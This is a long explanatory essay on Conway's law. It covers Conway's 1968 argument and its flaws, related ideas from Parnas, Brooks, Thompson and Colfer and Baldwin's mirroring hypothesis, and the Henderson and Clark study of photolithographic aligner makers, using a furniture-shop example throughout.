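# Conway's law: how team communication shapes software, and what changes when one person can build a whole system

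## What is Conway's law, and where did it come from?

Conway's law is the observation that an organisation tends to design systems that copy its own communication structure. That structure is who actually exchanges information with whom, which may differ a good deal from the official chart. The law is named after Melvin Conway, an American computer scientist who published the idea in a computing magazine in 1968. Programmers and their managers cite it most, usually to explain why a piece of software is divided the way it is. The word "law" here means an adage, a pattern that people believe they have noticed.

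Conway (1968) argued in *How Do Committees Invent?* that "organizations which design systems" are "constrained to produce designs which are copies of ...". This thesis appears in the third-last paragraph, and 42 years later Conway added a wry note to save readers from wading through 45 paragraphs to find it. In the note, Conway wrote more bluntly that the copying happens "inevitably".

A copy here has at least one part for every group of designers, and two parts connect where the groups that designed them dealt with each other. "Constrained" means that this happens even if the designers don't intend or notice it. The organisation cannot seriously pursue designs that would require conversations nobody in it is having, however good those designs might be.

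Suppose a company sells furniture online and has three teams of five programmers: one for the website, one for payments, one for the warehouse. Members of a team talk all day, but any two teams meet only once a week, with one person from each. A year later the shop's software will very probably consist of three programs. The website program sends an amount to the payments program and gets back an approval; the payments program sends the number of the paid order to the warehouse program. If a customer has paid for an armchair and now wants a sofa instead, all three programs need to act together. The shop will handle this badly, because no single team is responsible for it.

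If the company had instead divided the same fifteen people by product, with one team each for beds, tables and seating, each team would probably have built its own web pages, payment system and stock list. Swapping an armchair for a sofa would have been easy, but a customer who bought a bed and a table might have received two bills.

Conway had more than software in mind. He used "system" for any useful whole that people design out of diverse parts, including a theory, and he thought that writing the specifications for a weapon, recommending a response to a social problem and programming a computer were largely the same activity. The United States federal government interested him because it designs laws, treaties and policies and was itself designed, with the Constitution as the preliminary design. In the later note, Conway gave poverty in America as his favourite application, and asked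 readers to think about how the structures of the country's various governments affect their approaches to jobs, housing, education and health care.

### A rejected paper and its name

Conway wrote the article while managing research on peripheral systems at Univac, the computer division of Sperry Rand, where he was working on continuous speech recognition. He had a doctorate in mathematics, and he argued in a mathematical style. He drew organisations and systems as points joined by lines and gave a short "proof" (the quotation marks are his) that the two drawings must match. In 1967 he submitted the paper to *Harvard Business Review*. By his account, the editors rejected it because he had not proved his thesis. He then sent it to *Datamation*, the major computing magazine of the time, which published it in April 1968.

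Conway has since remarked that the rejection reflected differing notions of proof more than it reflected on the paper. That is fair with regard to the paper's logic, but a business editor who wanted data also had a reasonable objection. Conway had an argument and a few anecdotes, and there was little empirical evidence for his claim at the time, according to "Conway's Law," a chapter of O'Reilly's *Making Software*.

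George Mealy seems to have coined the name "Conway's Law". According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Larry L. Constantine*, a biographical page on a pioneer of software design, he named the law at a symposium on modular programming in July 1968, three months after Conway's article came out. The name is usually credited, including by Conway himself, to Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's operating system OS/360. Brooks seems to have made it famous by using it in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), a widely read book of essays on why large programming projects run late. It appears in a chapter on the documents a manager should keep, where Brooks observes that the organisation chart gets entangled with the specification of how the parts of the product fit together.

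The wording of the law changed as others repeated it. Brooks quoted Conway as writing that organisations produce "systems" which are copies of their communication structures, where Conway had written "designs". The difference is small but it matters, because Conway's design organisation produces a document, and other people may build the system. In public affairs, he noted, policies often discourage a group from acting on its own recommendations. In a 1979 textbook, Edward Yourdon and Larry Constantine reported a stronger form of the law, in which the structures of the organisation and the system are isomorphic, meaning that they match point for point. *Structured Design by Yourdon and Constantine* (Verhoeff, 2000) reproduces the passage. Conway had been more careful and allowed for one group designing several parts.

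Programmers turned Conway's law into a joke about compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, often in several passes over the text. In the version in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, four groups writing a compiler will produce a four-pass compiler. Tom Cheatham amended this to say that a group of N people will produce N − 1 passes, because somebody has to be the manager.

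### Modules, interfaces and dependencies

What Conway called subsystems are now usually called modules. A *module* is a part of a system that someone can build and change largely on its own. Modules can contain smaller modules, as an aeroplane contains a propulsion system, which contains a fuel system. An *interface* is the agreed way in which two modules work together. The word was new enough in 1968 that Conway explained it, as either the line joining two subsystems or the plug that attaches the line to one of them. In the furniture shop, the interface between the website and payments is the agreement that the website sends an order number and an amount and the payments program returns a yes or a no.

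A module has a *dependency* on another if a change to the second may force a change to the first. If the payments team starts to require the customer's postcode, the website team has to add a box for it, so the website depends on payments. Stevens, Myers and Constantine (1974), in *Structured design*, described the connections between modules as paths along which changes and errors spread: a change to one part causes an error in another, fixing that error requires a change somewhere else, and so on.

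*Coupling* is how many dependencies a system's modules have on one another. Constantine developed the idea in the mid-1960s, and he and Yourdon later suggested thinking of it as the probability that a programmer working on one module will have to take something about another into account. Coupling can be much higher than it looks when modules share data. Stevens and colleagues calculated that if M modules all use the same N data items, each item links every module to the M − 1 others, which gives N × M × (M − 1) paths along which a change can spread. Three modules that share 25 items have 25 × 3 × 2 = 150 such paths. If the shop's three teams had let their programs work directly on one common set of records, no team could safely have altered a record without asking the other two.

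A modular system has low coupling. A system's *architecture* is its division into modules and the dependencies between them. Conway thought that the architecture of a system copies the structure of the organisation that designs it.

David Parnas, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, worked out how a designer can draw the boundaries so that coupling stays low. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) calls the principle information hiding. The designer identifies the decisions that are likely to change, confines each one to a single module, and tells the programmers of the other modules only what they need in order to use it. His example was a small indexing program that takes lines of text, forms every version of each line that results from repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and lists all the versions in alphabetical order. Most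 programmers, he thought, would divide the program by steps, with a module each for reading, shifting, sorting and printing. Every module then works directly on the stored text, so changing how the characters are stored means changing every module. Parnas instead gave storage its own module, which the others call to get a particular character of a particular word, so the same change affects that module alone. Groups of programmers can also start working separately much sooner, because they agree on the names of some functions and the kind of data each one takes instead of jointly settling the storage formats, which is a large part of the work when the program is divided by steps.

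Parnas made his case by going through a list of likely changes to an example program. He said a good programmer could write it within a week or two, so he had to ask readers to treat it as if it were a large project. His most important idea for Conway's law is that a module should be thought of as a "responsibility assignment" rather than a piece of code. *Architectures, Coordination, and Distance* (1999) concludes from this that technical design and organisational design are inseparable, because dividing the system also divides the work among people.

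### Why everyone cannot talk to everyone

None of this would matter much if everyone in an organisation could keep everyone else informed, but the number of pairs who would need to talk grows much faster than the headcount. A group of n people has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so five people have 10 and fifty have 1,225. Conway gave the figure as roughly half the square of the headcount. Brooks gave the exact formula and pointed out that communication becomes harder still when three or four people have to meet to settle something together.

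Suppose every pair of people in a group needs half an hour a week to communicate. In a group of five, each person spends two hours a week on this. In a group of fifty, each person spends twenty-four and a half hours, which leaves less than half of the working week for design.

Organisations restrict who talks to whom. Conway thought even a moderately small organisation has to do this for people to get any work done, and Brooks thought the purpose of organisation was to reduce communication. The common method is a hierarchy in which everyone has one superior and no superior has more than about seven subordinates. Fifty people arranged this way have 49 reporting lines, 4 per cent of the 1,225 possible pairs. People also talk outside those lines. Brooks thought the organisation chart represented the real communication network poorly, and Conway expected systems to resemble the chart only to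 the extent that protocol restricts communication to the chain of command.

The fifteen programmers in the furniture shop can be paired in 105 ways. Thirty of those pairs are within teams and communicate constantly. Of the 75 pairs that cross teams, the weekly meetings keep three in contact. By Conway's reasoning, the software's interfaces will follow those three connections.

Brooks had seen managers try to keep everyone informed on OS/360, a project with more than 1,000 people at its peak, counting clerks and machine operators. The managers decided early on that every programmer should have a copy of all the project's documents. Within six months this workbook was about five feet thick. Changes came to some 150 pages a day, which each recipient had to file by hand until the project moved to microfiche. Parnas argued instead that programmers work best when they are shielded from the insides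 of other people's modules. Brooks objected in 1975 that this presupposes complete and precise interfaces, and that relying on anyone to achieve them was "a recipe for disaster". In the 1995 edition of his book, he conceded that Parnas had been right.

Brooks also wondered why pairs of programmers in garages had not replaced big industrial teams, since the pairs seemed to work much faster. He answered that the pairs were making a different kind of product. By his rule of thumb, a program that strangers can run, repair and extend, and that also works with other programs, takes nine times as much work as one that merely runs for its author. Large systems therefore took many people, who had to divide into groups that mostly did not talk to each other.

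For a single person the formula gives 1 × 0/2 = 0, so there are no pairs, teams or meetings for the design to copy. Conway had little reason to consider this case in 1968, when any sizeable system needed more than one designer. But AI coding agents, which plan, write, run and test code over many steps with little supervision, now let one person do work that used to take several teams. What becomes of Conway's law when the organisation that designs the system is one person?

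## Does Conway's argument prove the law?

The law's implications for a single designer depend on why it should hold for several. Conway's 1968 article gives his reason in a "proof" of two paragraphs and a footnote.

Conway compared his drawings of points and lines to a Tinker-Toy, a children's construction kit of sticks and wheels. In a drawing of a system, the points are modules and the lines are interfaces. In a drawing of an organisation, the points are groups, and a line joins two groups that deal with each other. The same drawing could represent both if the reader replaced "system" with "committee", "subsystem" with "subcommittee" and "interface" with "coordinator".

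Every module x in a system has a group X that designed it, so each point of the system corresponds to a point of the organisation. When modules x and y have an interface, somebody must have settled its details, such as the format of the message that sends an amount from the website program to the payments program. Conway concluded that X and Y must have negotiated and agreed on a specification, so a line joins them in the organisation, just as the interface joins x and y in the system. Every line in the system therefore has a counterpart in the organisation.

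Mathematicians call a mapping that preserves connections in this way a homomorphism. Conway did not specify a particular system, group of designers or level of detail, so that whatever he showed would hold for any of them.

### Four modules and three groups

Suppose the furniture shop's payments team also writes an invoicing program. The shop now has four modules but the same three teams, which still meet in pairs once a week. The website sends the payments program an amount, the payments program sends the invoicing program confirmation that the customer has paid, and the invoicing program sends the warehouse an invoice to pack with the armchair. Three of the six possible pairs of modules have an interface.

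| Modules | Interface? | Designers | Do the designers talk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website, payments | Yes | Website team, payments team | Yes |
| Payments, invoicing | Yes | Payments team | Yes, all day |
| Invoicing, warehouse | Yes | Payments team, warehouse team | Yes |
| Website, invoicing | No | Website team, payments team | Yes |
| Payments, warehouse | No | Payments team, warehouse team | Yes |
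| Website, warehouse | No | Website team, warehouse team | Yes |

Conway's rule maps both payments and invoicing to the payments team, so the interface between them becomes internal to that team. The other two interfaces become links between teams. Four modules in a row become three teams in a row, which is why Conway called the organisation a "collapsed version" of the system.

The strict definition in graph theory doesn't allow this. It requires linked points to map to linked points, and since no point is linked to itself, one team could never design two modules with an interface between them. *Conway's law, revised from a mathematical viewpoint* (Matsutani, Ohmori and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines a weaker mapping, in which linked points map either to linked points or to the same point. This version fits real teams, and Conway probably had it in mind, since he wrote that the two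 groups were "not necessarily distinct".

Under the weaker version, a homomorphism exists from any system to any organisation, because one can always map every module to a single group. The existence of a homomorphism is therefore trivial. Conway's claim has content only because the mapping must send each module to the group that designed it.

### No interface, no conversation?

Conway also argued that if x and y have no interface, their groups had nothing to negotiate, so no line joins X and Y. The last three rows of the table are counterexamples. The website has no interface with the invoicing program, yet the website team talks to the payments team, which owns the invoicing program, because the website has an interface with another of that team's programs. The same is true of the payments and warehouse teams.

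This is easy to repair by saying that two groups have no line between them if none of one group's modules has an interface with any of the other's. Conway presumably meant this, since his collapsed picture requires it. But the website and warehouse teams are a counterexample even to the repaired version, because they meet every week although their programs exchange nothing. They may discuss delivery times, or they may have considered an interface and decided against it. Conway could reply that only negotiation over an interface that exists should count, but then the step is true by definition.

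Conway needs the converse step only for his claim that the two structures are sometimes identical. The more important claim, that groups who do not communicate will not produce modules with an interface between them, follows from the first step alone.

Real projects break both steps, and the first one more often. *The Misalignment of Product Architecture and Organizational Structure in Complex Product Development* (Sosa, Eppinger and Rowles, 2004) compares the 569 interfaces between the parts of a large aircraft engine with the interactions between the teams that designed them. Where both teams belonged to the same larger group, 81 per cent of the 231 interfaces had a matching team interaction, compared with 48 per cent of the 338 interfaces between teams in different groups. In total, the study found a matching interaction for about 350 interfaces and none for about 220, nearly four in ten.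 It also counted 423 team interactions, so about 75 were between teams whose parts had no interface. Some teams with no recorded interaction may have settled their interface on an earlier engine or through a third team, but "must have negotiated" is still too strong as a description of what teams do during a project.

### What counts as negotiation

In a footnote to the proof, Conway conceded that his claim "may be trivial, hinging on the definition of meaningful negotiation". If anything that makes two modules fit together counts as negotiation, then the groups behind any two modules that fit have negotiated, and no one could find a counterexample.

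In the same footnote, Conway offers another reading, in which the claim rests on the observation that a design group "almost never will compromise its own design" to meet another group's needs unless it absolutely has to. This is a claim about how people behave, and it could be false. It also supports the converse step better than the first step, because groups that deal with each other only when forced to will have no dealings where there is no interface. Conway did not choose between the two readings.

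The most obvious objection is that people often build against published interfaces without speaking to the people who wrote them. The furniture shop's payments program probably charges customers' cards through an interface that a bank describes on a web page. The bank's programmers have never heard of the shop. If negotiation means a conversation, Conway's first step is false here. If reading the web page counts, the step holds, but then a line joins the bank to every shop whose programmers have read the page, and the law is no longer much help in working out who needs to talk to whom. Open-source developers also coordinate much of their work without conversation.

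Someone still has to notice when a published interface changes. The programmer Andy Wingo gave an example in *embracing conway's law* (wingolog, 2015). Chromium, the open-source browser underneath Google Chrome, uses a compression library called zlib, which a separate group develops. Chromium's developers keep their own copy of zlib instead of automatically importing each new release, because zlib's developers don't test their releases against Chromium. Wingo argued that by keeping a copy, Chromium's developers take over responsibility for it. The two groups never negotiated the interface between their work, which contradicts Conway's premise, but Chromium's developers do extra work to make up for the missing communication.

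The extra work can be considerable. In *Splitting the Organization and Integrating the Code*, Herbsleb and Grinter (1999) studied a software project whose developers worked at several sites. The hardest part was integration, or combining the separately written parts, and they attributed the problems between sites largely to the breakdown of informal communication. This is a single case, but it suggests a more defensible premise than Conway's, which is that people can connect two modules without talking to each other but will often have more trouble.

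Conway later reproduced on his website a Wikipedia passage stating that two modules "cannot interface correctly with each other" unless their designers communicate. The word "correctly" makes the premise a claim about quality. The claim is still false as an absolute rule, since many shops charge cards correctly through a bank they have never spoken to, but it is plausible and testable as a tendency.

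### From a matching structure to a constraint

Even if every interface did require a negotiation, Conway's proof would not establish his thesis that an organisation's communication structure constrains its designs. It would show only that the modules of any finished design can be mapped to the groups that designed them. If a company first worked out the ideal design and then told its employees to talk to whomever the design required, its communication structure would match the design perfectly even though the organisation had not constrained it.

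Conway claimed that the organisation rules some designs out. His argument needs two further premises. The first is that several designs could do the same job, since otherwise the organisation would have nothing to influence. He called this an "article of faith" among experienced designers. The second is that people cannot always start the conversations that a better design would require. Conway stated this condition when he wrote that an organisation will "stamp out an image of itself" to the extent that its communication structure is not completely flexible.

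Suppose the shop wants its web pages to show how many armchairs are in stock, which takes an interface between the website and the warehouse. If the two teams have stopped meeting and nobody thinks of arranging a call, the pages will probably go without the stock figures. Matsutani and colleagues say more generally that when the ideal system has no homomorphism to the organisation, the organisation produces a version with some of the connections missing. The teams might instead pass the stock figures through the payments program, because the payments team still meets both of the others. Then the payments program carries data it has no use for, and the payments team has to be careful not to break the connection. But the constraint disappears if someone from the website team can just ring the warehouse team.

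At the other extreme, Matsutani and colleagues note that an organisation can support any design if it has a separate member for each module and all its members are in contact with each other. They add that this does not account for the effort of so much communication.

Conway had several reasons to think that real organisations are not very flexible. Designers need a preliminary idea of the system before they can divide the work, and they have to form it when they know least. Each time they delegate a part, they narrow what somebody is supposed to think about, which leaves fewer designs within reach. Reorganising later is expensive, makes the designers look uncertain, and can mean abandoning their own creation, which is painful. Conway concluded that no design group is "both organized and unbiased", and that the problem gets worse as the organisation grows. These are sensible observations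 about management, but they are not part of the proof. How strongly the law holds depends on how strong these obstacles are, and that differs between organisations.

The word "copies" is also stronger than the argument supports. If an organisation can't start new conversations, it can't build interfaces between the work of teams that don't talk, but it doesn't have to build one for every pair of teams that do. The shop's three teams could have produced a system with either two or three interfaces between teams, so their communication limited the design without fully determining it.

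### The stronger wording of 1979

Yourdon and Constantine first gave the law in a mild form, saying that the structure of a system "reflects" the structure of the organisation that built it. They then reported it as an isomorphism, which is much stronger because it requires that every module has exactly one group, every group has exactly one module, and two modules have an interface if and only if their groups communicate. The shop has four modules and three teams, so it can't meet these conditions.

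Yourdon and Constantine inferred from the stronger wording that if two teams do not communicate, their modules will "by definition" neither communicate nor share any facilities. The phrase "by definition" suggests the trivial reading of Conway's footnote. Their point about sharing is more useful. They cited an estimate that a single compiler for FORTRAN, ALGOL, PL/I and COBOL, if designed as a whole, would be only about 25 per cent larger than one for PL/I alone. In practice, separate groups wrote separate compilers and solved many of the same problems again.

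They also described a "Thousand Module Effect," in which a manager who puts a thousand programmers to work before the design is complete will get a system with at least a thousand modules, even if the problem needed only 150. They mentioned operating systems and government data-processing systems as examples but didn't count the modules in any of them.

In *Organization and Architecture* (1999), James Coplien of Bell Labs credited Conway with the strong version, the postulate that the two structures are isomorphic. The difference matters when applying the law to real teams. De Pauw's *Beyond the Shades of Conway's Law* (2026) points out that an isomorphism would mean no team could ever be responsible for more than one service.

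De Pauw then describes the homomorphism as running from the organisation to the system, which reverses Conway's direction and undoes the point. A mapping sends each starting point to exactly one destination, so if it starts from teams, several teams can share a module but one team can't have two. Conway's mapping starts from modules, so it allows a team to have any number of them, but it can't represent several teams designing one module together. Matsutani and colleagues allow for this with an even looser mapping between connected parts of the two networks, in which a cluster of teams can correspond to one module.

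### Conway's examples

Conway supported his argument with a few stories. In the best-known one, a contract research organisation had eight people to write a COBOL compiler and an ALGOL compiler. After estimating the difficulty and time, it assigned five people to the COBOL compiler and three to the ALGOL compiler. The COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three.

Conway's compiler example doesn't show whether team size or difficulty determined the number of phases. The organisation put more people on COBOL because it expected COBOL to be harder, and a harder compiler may need more phases whoever writes it. Separating the two explanations would require giving the same compiler to groups of different sizes. Conway did not name the organisation or describe how the eight people divided their work.

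In another of Conway's stories, a commander-in-chief told two military services to develop a common weapon system. After great effort, "they produced a copy of their organization chart." Conway's drawing shows common logistics, designed by a common logistics agency, alongside special weapons for each service. But the services may have needed different weapons, in which case the split would have been sensible.

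Conway also argued that ordinary computer systems consisted of hardware, system software and application programs because a different group designed each part: the manufacturer's engineers, the manufacturer's programmers and the customer's programmers. He claimed that in the rare cases where the hardware and system software worked well together, the engineers and programmers did too. He also noted that the great leaps in compiler design came when new kinds of groups entered a field that computer manufacturers had dominated, first a small university research team and then an independent software house. This last example fits the thesis better than the others, because the job stayed roughly the same while the organisation changed. But newcomers also bring new ideas and have no old product to protect, which could also explain the leaps.

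These are all anecdotes that Conway picked because they fit. They illustrate the law and what he meant by a copy, but we can't learn from them how often organisations produce designs that look nothing like their own structure.

### Why large systems fall apart

Conway used the law to explain why the structures of large systems tend to disintegrate during development. His evidence was the large military information systems of the preceding dozen years. He thought the process had three steps.

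In the first step, too many people join the design. When the system becomes almost too complicated for its initial designer to understand, the designer can either struggle to simplify it or delegate parts of it. Managers push for delegation because they will look incompetent if they miss a deadline without having used all the available staff, and because their prestige depends on the size of their budgets. Once a large design organisation exists, somebody will find work for it, and Conway suspected that this was the most common cause of badly designed systems.

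Conventional accounting makes the mistake harder to see because it treats two people working for a year and a hundred people working for a week as about the same effort, roughly a hundred person-weeks. But two people form one pair and a hundred people form 4,950, so the two groups can't organise themselves in the same way. If the law holds, they won't design similar systems either, and comparing their efforts by cost makes little sense. Conway expected the two people, "if they are well chosen and survive the experience", to produce the better system.

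In the second step, communication fragments. Managers put the enlarged group into a hierarchy, and many conversations the design needs never take place.

In the third step, the design fragments in the same places. Conway thought that managers could control the first two steps and that the third followed directly from the homomorphism. He was too confident about the third step because it assumes, like the rest of his argument, that modules will not fit together unless their designers talk to each other, and published interfaces can sometimes replace those conversations.

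The first two steps have better support. Yourdon and Constantine retell a story from George Mealy about IBM's OS/360 operating system. About 50 technical people were working on it when an analysis showed that they would need twice the planned time. IBM doubled the staff four times and nearly a fifth, which means well over 800 people, and the project still did worse than the forecast for the original 50. Yourdon and Constantine thought, in hindsight, that the only promising option would have been to keep the best 25 and let the others go. They add that the larger staff produced a more complex system, as Conway would have expected, but they offer no comparison with what 25 people would have built.

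Conway recommended organising a design effort according to its need for communication. But who needs to talk to whom depends on the current design, and the first design is almost never the best one. He therefore wanted design organisations to stay lean and flexible, so that they could change when the design did.

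## Does the organisation shape the system, or the system the organisation?

Conway argued that the organisation shapes the design, but his article also describes the reverse. The preliminary design determines the first groups, which then limit how the design can develop. Conway observed that whoever organises a design team has already made certain design decisions, "explicitly or otherwise".

Conway studied mainly how the organisation shapes the system. The sociologist James D. Thompson had studied the opposite influence a year earlier in *Organizations in Action* (1967), a book about why organisations have their structures. In *The mirroring hypothesis*, Colfer and Baldwin (2016) traced the same idea to both men and found no evidence that either knew of the other.

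### Starting from the work

Thompson began with tasks and worked out who belongs together. *The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019) lists the steps. Organisations that act rationally group people to minimise coordination costs. They first put people who are reciprocally interdependent, meaning that each needs something from the other, in one local group with some autonomy. If there are no such people, they group those whose work is sequential, meaning that one person's output is the next person's input.

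Sometimes too many people depend on one another to work as a single group. According to Colfer and Baldwin, Thompson proposed that managers then build a hierarchy upwards from the work by ranking the dependencies, forming small groups around the strongest, and combining those groups into a larger one. He also assumed that conflict becomes more likely as people depend on each other more, so the larger group gives them someone who can settle disputes.

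In the furniture shop, the website and payments programs need each other, while the payments program needs nothing back from the warehouse program. Thompson would probably have put the website and payments programmers in one team of ten, with the warehouse team next to it under the same manager. Conway would have started from the three existing teams and predicted three programs.

Thompson's method requires managers to recognise interdependence. Victor and Blackburn (1987), in *Interdependence*, argued that his concept was not good enough for empirical or practical work on complex organisations. Managers can also change the dependencies. If the website handed the customer over to the payments program for the rest of the purchase, the website would no longer have to wait for an answer, and Thompson's reason for merging the two teams would be much weaker.

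People can change both the organisation and the system, though doing so takes effort, but Colfer and Baldwin think that each profession tends to treat one of them as fixed. Management scholars often take technical dependencies as given and look for the right organisation, while engineers take the organisation as given and adjust the system. Burton, Sarpong and O'Regan, in *Architectural correspondence, architectural misting and innovation*, write that research on Conway's direction, from organisation to system, is much scarcer than research on the opposite one. Management scholars call Conway's direction the "reverse" hypothesis.

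In some historical cases, the system changed first and the organisation followed. After IBM introduced System/360, the first modular computer system, specialist firms entered the industry to make single modules, and the industry split up. The bicycle industry instead consolidated after Shimano introduced a drive train whose parts worked better as a set. Customers stopped wanting separate parts, and the specialists who made them left the business.

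Colfer and Baldwin also describe firms whose designs did not match their own structure, such as Black and Decker, which created a common platform of standard components for its power tools. They count this as a contradiction of Conway. I think it is a weaker one than they suggest, because the platform came out of intense collaboration between several departments. The departments seem to have started communicating in the ways the new design required before the design existed, and Conway expected an organisation to copy its structure into its designs only to the extent that its communication is inflexible.

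### Alice, Bob and Carol

A match between an organisation and its system looks the same whichever came first. Colfer and Baldwin therefore define the mirroring hypothesis as the claim that the ties between people will correspond to the technical dependencies in their work, without specifying which shapes the other.

They explain it with three tasks, where Task 2 depends on Task 1 and Task 3 is independent of both. A technical dependency matrix records the dependency with an x in Task 2's row and Task 1's column.

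| Technical dependencies | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task 1** | – | | |
| **Task 2** | x | – | |
| **Task 3** | | | – |

Alice takes Task 1, Bob takes Task 2 and Carol takes Task 3. A second matrix, the organisational ties matrix, has their names on the diagonal and an entry wherever two of them have a tie.

| Organisational ties | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
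| **Task 1** | Alice | | |
| **Task 2** | Alice–Bob | Bob | |
| **Task 3** | | | Carol |

The hypothesis predicts that the two matrices have entries in the same cells, so Alice and Bob should have a tie, and Carol should have none with either of them. Thompson reasons from the upper matrix to the lower one, while Conway reasons from the lower to the upper. If Alice had taken Task 2 as well, the dependency would fall inside her own work, and there would be no tie to look for.

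Conway was thinking of communication, but Colfer and Baldwin also count working in the same place or for the same employer as ties between people. Conversations are brief and hard to observe, but researchers can easily find out where people sit, and people who sit together talk more. A common employer matters because coordination can require people to cooperate and settle disputes as well as exchange information, and a manager can end an argument quickly. The wider definition makes the hypothesis easier to test, but two studies of "mirroring" may have measured quite different things.

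The hypothesis comes in two forms. The descriptive form is that ties between teams are more likely where their programs depend on each other than where they don't. The counterexamples that invalidated Conway's proof don't refute this form, because it describes a tendency. The website and warehouse teams, who meet every week although their programs exchange nothing, only weaken the correlation.

The normative form is that mirrored systems perform well and unmirrored ones poorly. Testing it requires a measure of success, such as cost or market share, in addition to the two matrices. Either form could be true without the other. Companies might copy their structure into their products out of habit and do worse as a result, or mirroring might work very well but be rare. Colfer and Baldwin reviewed 142 studies, split about evenly between the two forms, and found mirroring common among firms but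 much less so in open collaborative projects.

### Saving attention

Colfer and Baldwin explain mirroring as a way to save scarce attention and knowledge. People who build a complex system keep running into problems where one part affects another, and they need ties to one another to solve these problems together. Ties take up time, so mirroring puts them where the problems are most likely to arise.

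Suppose twenty people have one task each, and thirty pairs of tasks have a dependency. Twenty people form 190 pairs. If every pair talks for half an hour a week, the conversations take 190 working hours a week, or nine and a half per person. If only the thirty pairs with a dependency talk, the conversations take 30 hours, or an average of an hour and a half per person. People also don't have to learn about parts of the system that don't affect them, which is what Parnas wanted from information hiding.

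Nobody has to plan this. If the payments team keeps breaking the website, the two teams will probably start to meet more often, and keep meeting for as long as the trouble persists. Or they may get tired of meeting and change the software so that one team's changes stop affecting the other. Meeting adds a tie between the teams and changing the software removes a dependency, but both bring the matrices closer together. People adjust whichever side is easier to change at the time, which is the best reason for not choosing between Thompson and Conway.

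The explanation also accounts for the bank whose payment interface thousands of shops use without talking to the bank. Colfer and Baldwin borrow a distinction from research on organisation design and limit their claim to what they call epistemic interdependence, where one person has to predict what another will do to choose well. If people understand a dependency thoroughly, they can write it down as a rule or standard. The shop's programmers don't need to predict what the bank's programmers will do, because the published interface contains what they need to know.

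A written interface can fail when people wrongly believe they understand the dependency. Chrysler gave a supplier explicit specifications for the Jeep Cherokee's windscreen wipers. The supplier misunderstood some of them, the design failed, and the two companies had to start again. The second time, they held face-to-face meetings and spoke on the phone every day, and the design succeeded.

Colfer and Baldwin note in a footnote that simple systems do not need mirroring because they are easy to comprehend. If two friends wrote Parnas's small indexing program, each could read all of it, so it would hardly matter how they divided the work. This follows from the theory, because mirroring helps by saving attention, and neither friend would be short of it. But they do not explain how to tell when a system stops being simple, which presumably depends on who has to understand it.

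### When the links change

People who ignore something to save attention may miss it when it starts to matter. Henderson and Clark (1990) examined this problem in *Architectural Innovation*. They distinguish knowledge of a product's components from knowledge of how the components fit together, and call a change "architectural" if it alters the links between components but leaves the basic idea behind each one intact.

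Henderson and Clark's "Architectural Innovation" (1990) uses the example of a company that makes large ceiling fans. Its motor and blade groups report to the same supervisor and meet weekly because the motor affects the blade. The controls designers have learned that they need to know the motor's torque and power but can mostly ignore its materials. These habits work well until somebody invents the portable fan. It has the same parts, but the motor now sits in the room with the blade, and size and weight matter in new ways. The motor and blade designers will keep meeting, but they may discuss the wrong things.

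A ties matrix would not show this problem, because it records who talks to whom, not what they talk about. The example also gives a reason for Conway's premise that people cannot always start the conversations a better design requires. They may be free to start them but not know that anything is missing.

Henderson and Clark tested the idea on the makers of photolithographic aligners, the machines that position a patterned mask over a silicon wafer and shine light through it to make computer chips. They collected sales and development costs for every product project from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. The basic technology barely changed, but the links between components changed four times, and each time the leading company lost its place. The table shows shares of total inflation-adjusted sales for each type of machine up to 1986.

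| Type of aligner | Leader | Share of the previous type's leader |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Cobilt, 44% | – |
| Proximity | Canon, 67% | Cobilt, none recorded |
| Scanning projection | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | Canon, 21% |
| First-generation stepper | GCA, 55% | Perkin-Elmer, 10% |
| Second-generation stepper | Nikon, 70% | GCA, 12% |

Kasper Instruments, another early maker, supplied about half of the market for contact aligners by 1973. In a contact aligner the mask touches the wafer, which can damage both. A proximity aligner leaves a small gap between them. Both machines have a mechanism that separates the mask from the wafer, but in a contact aligner its accuracy hardly matters, because the mask and wafer are pressed together when the light comes on. In a proximity aligner the mechanism has to hold the mask perfectly parallel to the wafer and at exactly the right height, which depends largely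 on how the mechanism fits with the rest of the machine.

Kasper sold a proximity aligner before Canon did, but Kasper had only slightly modified the old mechanism. When customers complained about accuracy, Kasper blamed errors in their processing of the wafers, which had been the usual cause of trouble with contact aligners. When Canon's machine appeared, Kasper's engineers judged it by the criteria they used for their own machines and called it a copy. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

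GCA fits Conway's law more closely. It divided its engineers by component, and communication between departments followed the design of its first stepper. Nikon's machine was better mainly because of how its optical system worked with the other parts. Few engineers at GCA were responsible for how parts worked together, and they had great difficulty working out what Nikon had done.

The evidence has limits. Many of the interviewees were explaining events from years before and already knew which companies had won, although Henderson and Clark did send their histories back to the participants for correction. The companies also had other problems, including rapid changes of top management at Kasper. And Henderson and Clark acknowledge that they assumed a company's knowledge and information channels come to mirror its product. Their study shows what may happen to a mirrored organisation when the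 product changes, but not how many organisations are mirrored.

Later authors disagree about which direction of influence the paper supports. Colfer and Baldwin cite it as evidence that organisations influence designs, and Burton and colleagues cite it as evidence that products influence organisations. Both readings are fair, because the old product first shaped the organisation, and the organisation then got in the way of the new product.

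### Knowing more than you make

Colfer and Baldwin call this the mirroring "trap" and favour partial mirroring as the remedy. The company still divides tasks to match the parts of the system, but its people know about more than their own tasks.

The best-known evidence that companies need to understand components they don't make comes from aircraft engines. Engine makers buy many components from specialist suppliers, and strict mirroring would suggest that they don't need to know how those components work. Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt (2001), in *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm*, studied engine control systems and concluded that the makers need to know more than they make, because the technologies in an engine develop at different speeds and its parts affect each other in unpredictable ways. Prencipe (2000) adds that engine makers must understand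 how a component works inside to specify it, test it and fit it into the engine. A company that keeps this wider knowledge and coordinates the suppliers is called a systems integrator.

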